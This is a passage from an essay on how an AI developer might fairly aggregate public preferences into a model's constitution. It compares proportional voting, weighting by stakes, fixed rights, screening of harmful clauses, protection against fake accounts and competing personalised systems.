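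The calculation changes if each group sends one delegate, as countries might in a global consultation. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, look for voting weights that give every individual equal influence. If everyone's views are independent and follow the same distribution, the weights should be proportional to the square root of each group's size. This is because the typical view in a large group is more reliably close to the centre, so its delegate casts the deciding vote more often than the weight alone suggests. Groups of 60, 30 and 10 would get about 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the votes. But once opinion is polarised along group lines, the right weights quickly become proportional to group size itself. Groups whose members agree with one another fit the polarised case, but countries may not.

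### When some people have more at stake

Equal claims are plausible if the norms affect everyone about equally. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests. Strong feelings alone do not give someone a stake. On this view, equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in general elections. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies a similar principle to AI, using philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength.

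Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their proposal with a simple theorem. In a vote between options x and y, let person i's vote have the weight

|f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|,

where I_i measures how well an option serves i's interests, and f is a function that gives more importance to gains for people who are worse off. If people vote according to their interests, the option with more weight behind it is always the one with the higher total of f(I_i), because the gains of those who vote for it exceed the losses of those who vote against it. If f is the square root, for example, a person whose interests would rise from 1 to 4 has the same weight as one who would go from 16 to 25, although the second gain is three times as large.

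This is still a form of majority rule, in which the side with more weight gets everything. A developer could use the weights in a proportional rule instead. Suppose every clause matters four times as much to each of the 10 as to anyone else. The 10 then count as 40 people in a population of 130, and Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) gives the three groups five, two and three places instead of six, three and one.

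Someone has to set the weights, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that organisers often know roughly how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer, so a vote is still useful. For instance, people who take several medicines clearly have more at stake in a clause about drug interactions, but similar evidence is hard to think of for a clause about humour. Conitzer and colleagues add that weighting breaks *anonymity*, the requirement that swapping two people's ballots leaves the result unchanged. They leave open whether AI developers should follow this democratic norm.

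Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem with differences in moral competence, and would depart from equality only where a publicly defensible measure exists, such as age. The same policy seems sensible for stakes. Equal weights would be the default, and a developer would have to publish its evidence for using any other weights. Otherwise it could choose weights that produce the constitution it already wanted.

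### Basic interests and harmful demands

Even well-chosen weights may fail to protect a very small group. Suppose two people in 100 are hiding from violent former partners and need a clause that stops the model from helping to find their addresses. With ten places, they are only a fifth of a quota, so extended justified representation gives them no claim, however serious the danger. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat their safety as a right. They argue that rights follow from the same principle as proportional power, because a person has nearly all the stakes in their own thoughts, movements and physical safety. On this view, a majority should not decide such matters at all.

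Small groups may also deserve more attention because of what they know. Coyne points out that people outside a group often cannot anticipate how a decision will harm it. So when annotators provide evidence about harm, including a wide range of people matters more than matching the population exactly. One person who has been stalked may notice a danger that 99 others overlook, and the developer should act on that warning because it is correct, however few people gave it.

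The opposite problem is a group that wants to harm others. If ten people are enough to fill a quota, ten who approve a clause telling the model to mock another group's religion have the same claim as ten who want their own religion respected. A rule that only counts approvals cannot distinguish between these claims. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence relevant to alignment but not its final standard.

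Weighting by stakes helps a little, since being mocked usually matters more than enjoying the mockery. A developer could also screen the candidate clauses before the vote. Steingrüber and Baum describe a hybrid process in which people say what matters to them, and experts then add missing considerations or veto some. A screening panel could reject clauses that deny other people the treatment their supporters expect for themselves. This test would exclude the mockery clause but allow one permitting serious criticism of any religion. The panel should publish its test before seeing the clauses, because deciding case by case would let it reject whatever it dislikes.

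### Who counts as a stakeholder

A group's share also depends on who else takes part. Suppose the model in the example also serves 100 people abroad, of whom 20 agree with the group of 60, ten with the group of 30 and 70 with the group of 10. The groups now have 80, 40 and 80 members, so their shares of the ten places change from six, three and one to four, two and four, although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic's consultation in 2023 included only US adults, while OpenAI's in 2025 covered 19 countries. Theories of proportional voting give no reason to prefer either choice of participants.

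Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle suggests that everyone with a stake in a decision should have some power over it, and that people with no stake should have none. Most norms for a model used worldwide would then need a worldwide consultation, while local questions could be left to the people concerned. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals would need representatives. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the power of people who cannot represent themselves to suitable trustees. For future generations, they suggest that the whole electorate act as trustee, so that a few trustees don't hold the voting power of billions of unborn people.

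Groups can also add fake members. Conitzer and colleagues mention *false-name-proofness*, which means nobody can gain by using several accounts. A rule that gives bigger groups more influence cannot have this property if it measures size by counting accounts. In the example, twelve fake accounts that all approve one new clause would raise the number of participants to 112 and the quota to 11.2. The fakes would be entitled to a place, and the group of 10 would lose its guarantee. If the developer instead chose the most approved clauses, twelve fakes would get nothing, but 61 fakes could take all ten places. Proportional rules make small frauds worthwhile but limit what they can win. The developer therefore needs to check identities or choose the participants itself.

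Recruiting real people is harder to judge. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, found that union form letters recurred across aviation cases and made every model appear to represent labour groups better than it did. With a corrected measure, every group's representation was within a few per cent of proportional. Form letters can express real opinions, but an open consultation gives more influence to the groups that organise best. Inviting people at random reduces this advantage.

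Differences in turnout do not always distort the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a 40 per cent minority with a lot at stake can beat a 60 per cent majority with little at stake if enough of the majority stays at home, which is the result that weighting votes by stakes would give.

### Fair complaints without a threat to leave

Whether proportionality confers legitimacy depends on what legitimacy means. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines it as recognition by the people subject to an authority, and uses social media to show that a useful system can still provoke a political backlash. By this definition, a slate in the core is not automatically legitimate, because few people have heard of the core and some will think the majority should get its way. Steingrüber and Baum add that every democratic procedure assumes something, such as equal votes, that people could reasonably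 reject. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a fair process does not remove other causes of misalignment.

The premise is more plausible as the moral claim that an outcome is better justified if no group has a fair complaint about it. The core defines such complaints by what a group could get if it left with its share. Berker and colleagues point out that leaving is a real threat in federated learning, because dissatisfied participants can withdraw their data and computing power and train their own model. Stakeholders in a consultation contribute only their opinions, and ten people out of 100 cannot leave with a usable tenth of a chatbot, so the core does not predict whether groups will stay.

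It can still identify a fair complaint. If a group of 30 gets only one of ten places, its members can say that three places would have served all of them better, and that the developer gave the rest of their share to other people. The complaint is about how the developer divided something scarce to which everyone had an equal claim, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to leave. Residents of a district where the city spends nothing can object in the same way, even though they cannot take their taxes elsewhere.

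However, the core does not account for how a group's proposal affects everyone else. That would be reasonable if the group really left and took its norms with it, but in a shared constitution its clauses also apply to people who did not want them. The formal definition treats a group of 30 that wants more caution about health the same as a group of 30 that wants the model to insult foreigners, although only the first has a good complaint if it is left out. A developer should take a blocking group as a reason to reconsider the slate, but not as proof that it is unfair.

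### Several systems instead of one

A group can sometimes leave a shared system, because the developer or a competitor can build another one. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up when its members cannot agree on a restaurant. A developer could decide on the groups in advance, for instance one per country, or collect people's views first and then look for groups. Berker and colleagues cite the idea that complaints like those used to define the core can show when separate systems would be better.

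In the example, though, the core does not account for a large benefit of splitting. If each group had its own system with a ten-clause constitution, everyone would get ten clauses they approve, and total utility would be 1,000 units instead of 460. Yet the slate with six, three and one places is in the core, so no group would have a formal complaint against it. The core lets ten people claim only one place, while a separate constitution would give them ten new ones. When a developer considers another system, the constraint is money and staff rather than places, so a better test would be whether a group's share of the budget could pay for a version its members prefer. If a new version cost 5 per cent of the budget, the group of ten could afford one, but a group of three could not.

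Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. They add that separate systems would not solve the problem of dangerous chemicals, because anyone with bad intentions would choose the most permissive one.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study whether a market could serve different users even if no provider shares their goals. A drug company's medical assistant, for example, might favour the company's own products. Their main condition is, roughly, that each user's interests are a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of what the providers want for that user. Any change that helps the user must then help at least one provider, which gives that provider a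 reason to offer the change and attract the user.

Under this condition, if providers can treat each user differently, each user does almost as well in every equilibrium as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that used only the information all providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, this guarantee fails. The models can then give users almost no useful information in equilibrium, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. New users with unusual preferences can also worsen the outcome for existing users when everyone shares a model, but not when providers personalise.

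This guarantee does not depend on group size, so someone with rare views could do as well as a member of the 60. Collina and colleagues tested their condition on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. The fit improved as they added providers, but some groups remained harder to serve. They did not test actual competition, and the theory assumes that users always choose the best provider. The guarantee also protects only users, not the people their conversations might harm. Personalisation could therefore reduce the number of norms people have to share, but some would remain.

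### Rival standards on the same ten places

For the norms that remain, other standards would divide the ten places differently. In the following table, each approved clause again counts as one unit of utility:

| Standard | Places for the 60 | Places for the 30 | Places for the 10 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 10 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
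| Proportional influence | 6 | 3 | 1 | 460 |
| Fixed rights, then proportional influence | 5 | 2 | 3 | 390 |
| Worst-off group first | 4 | 3 | 3 | 360 |

Total utility and majority rule agree here only because every clause has the same value. If the 10 valued each of their clauses seven times as much, each would yield 70 units, more than the 60 from a clause of the largest group. Maximising total utility would then give the 10 all ten places, while majority rule would still give them none. PAV with the same weights would give them four. Proportional influence is less sensitive than total utility to mistakes about how much people care, which is a strong reason to prefer it when a developer can only guess.

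Helping the worst-off group first gives each group three places and the largest group the remaining one. This standard depends too heavily on how the groups divide. If one of the 10 had completely different tastes from everyone else, there would be four groups. That person alone would get two places and the 60 would get three, which does not treat the 100 people equally. The standard is more attractive if "worst-off" means people who are disadvantaged in life instead of those with the fewest clauses. Gabriel uses "worst-off" in roughly this sense in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, arguing that AI in some settings must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to its effects on the worst-off.

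Equal treatment of groups makes more sense for political answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one with *maximum equal approval*. Among answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, this is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, regardless of each side's size. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 controversial issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side met the standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 per cent on average. People approved of these answers less than of answers that simply took their side, by an average of under 10 per cent.

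This is encouraging, but an answer can present both sides in two paragraphs, whereas a rule about when to refuse a request usually has to favour one. Stray and colleagues also aim specifically for a source that people on both sides can trust, which they think is better for hostile groups than several conflicting sources. They note that a developer could adapt their method to make approval proportional to the size of each side.

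In the version with fixed rights, three of the small group's clauses protect basic interests, for example by forbidding the model to help anyone harass people for their religion. The developer adopts these three without a vote, and PAV gives five of the other seven places to the 60 and two to the 30. Each of the larger groups gets one place fewer than under simple proportionality. This loss seems fair if the three clauses prevent serious harm, but not if they merely reflect the group's tastes. Steingrüber and Baum recommend a similar approach that combines expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

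Fixed rights with proportional influence over the rest is the standard that best meets the objections about basic interests and harmful demands. Its weakness is that each place reserved for a right leaves fewer for the vote. With three of the ten places reserved, the quota rises from 10 people to just over 14, so a group of 12 that could once claim a clause no longer can. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the list of rights short, or by adding the rights to the constitution without counting them among the ten places.
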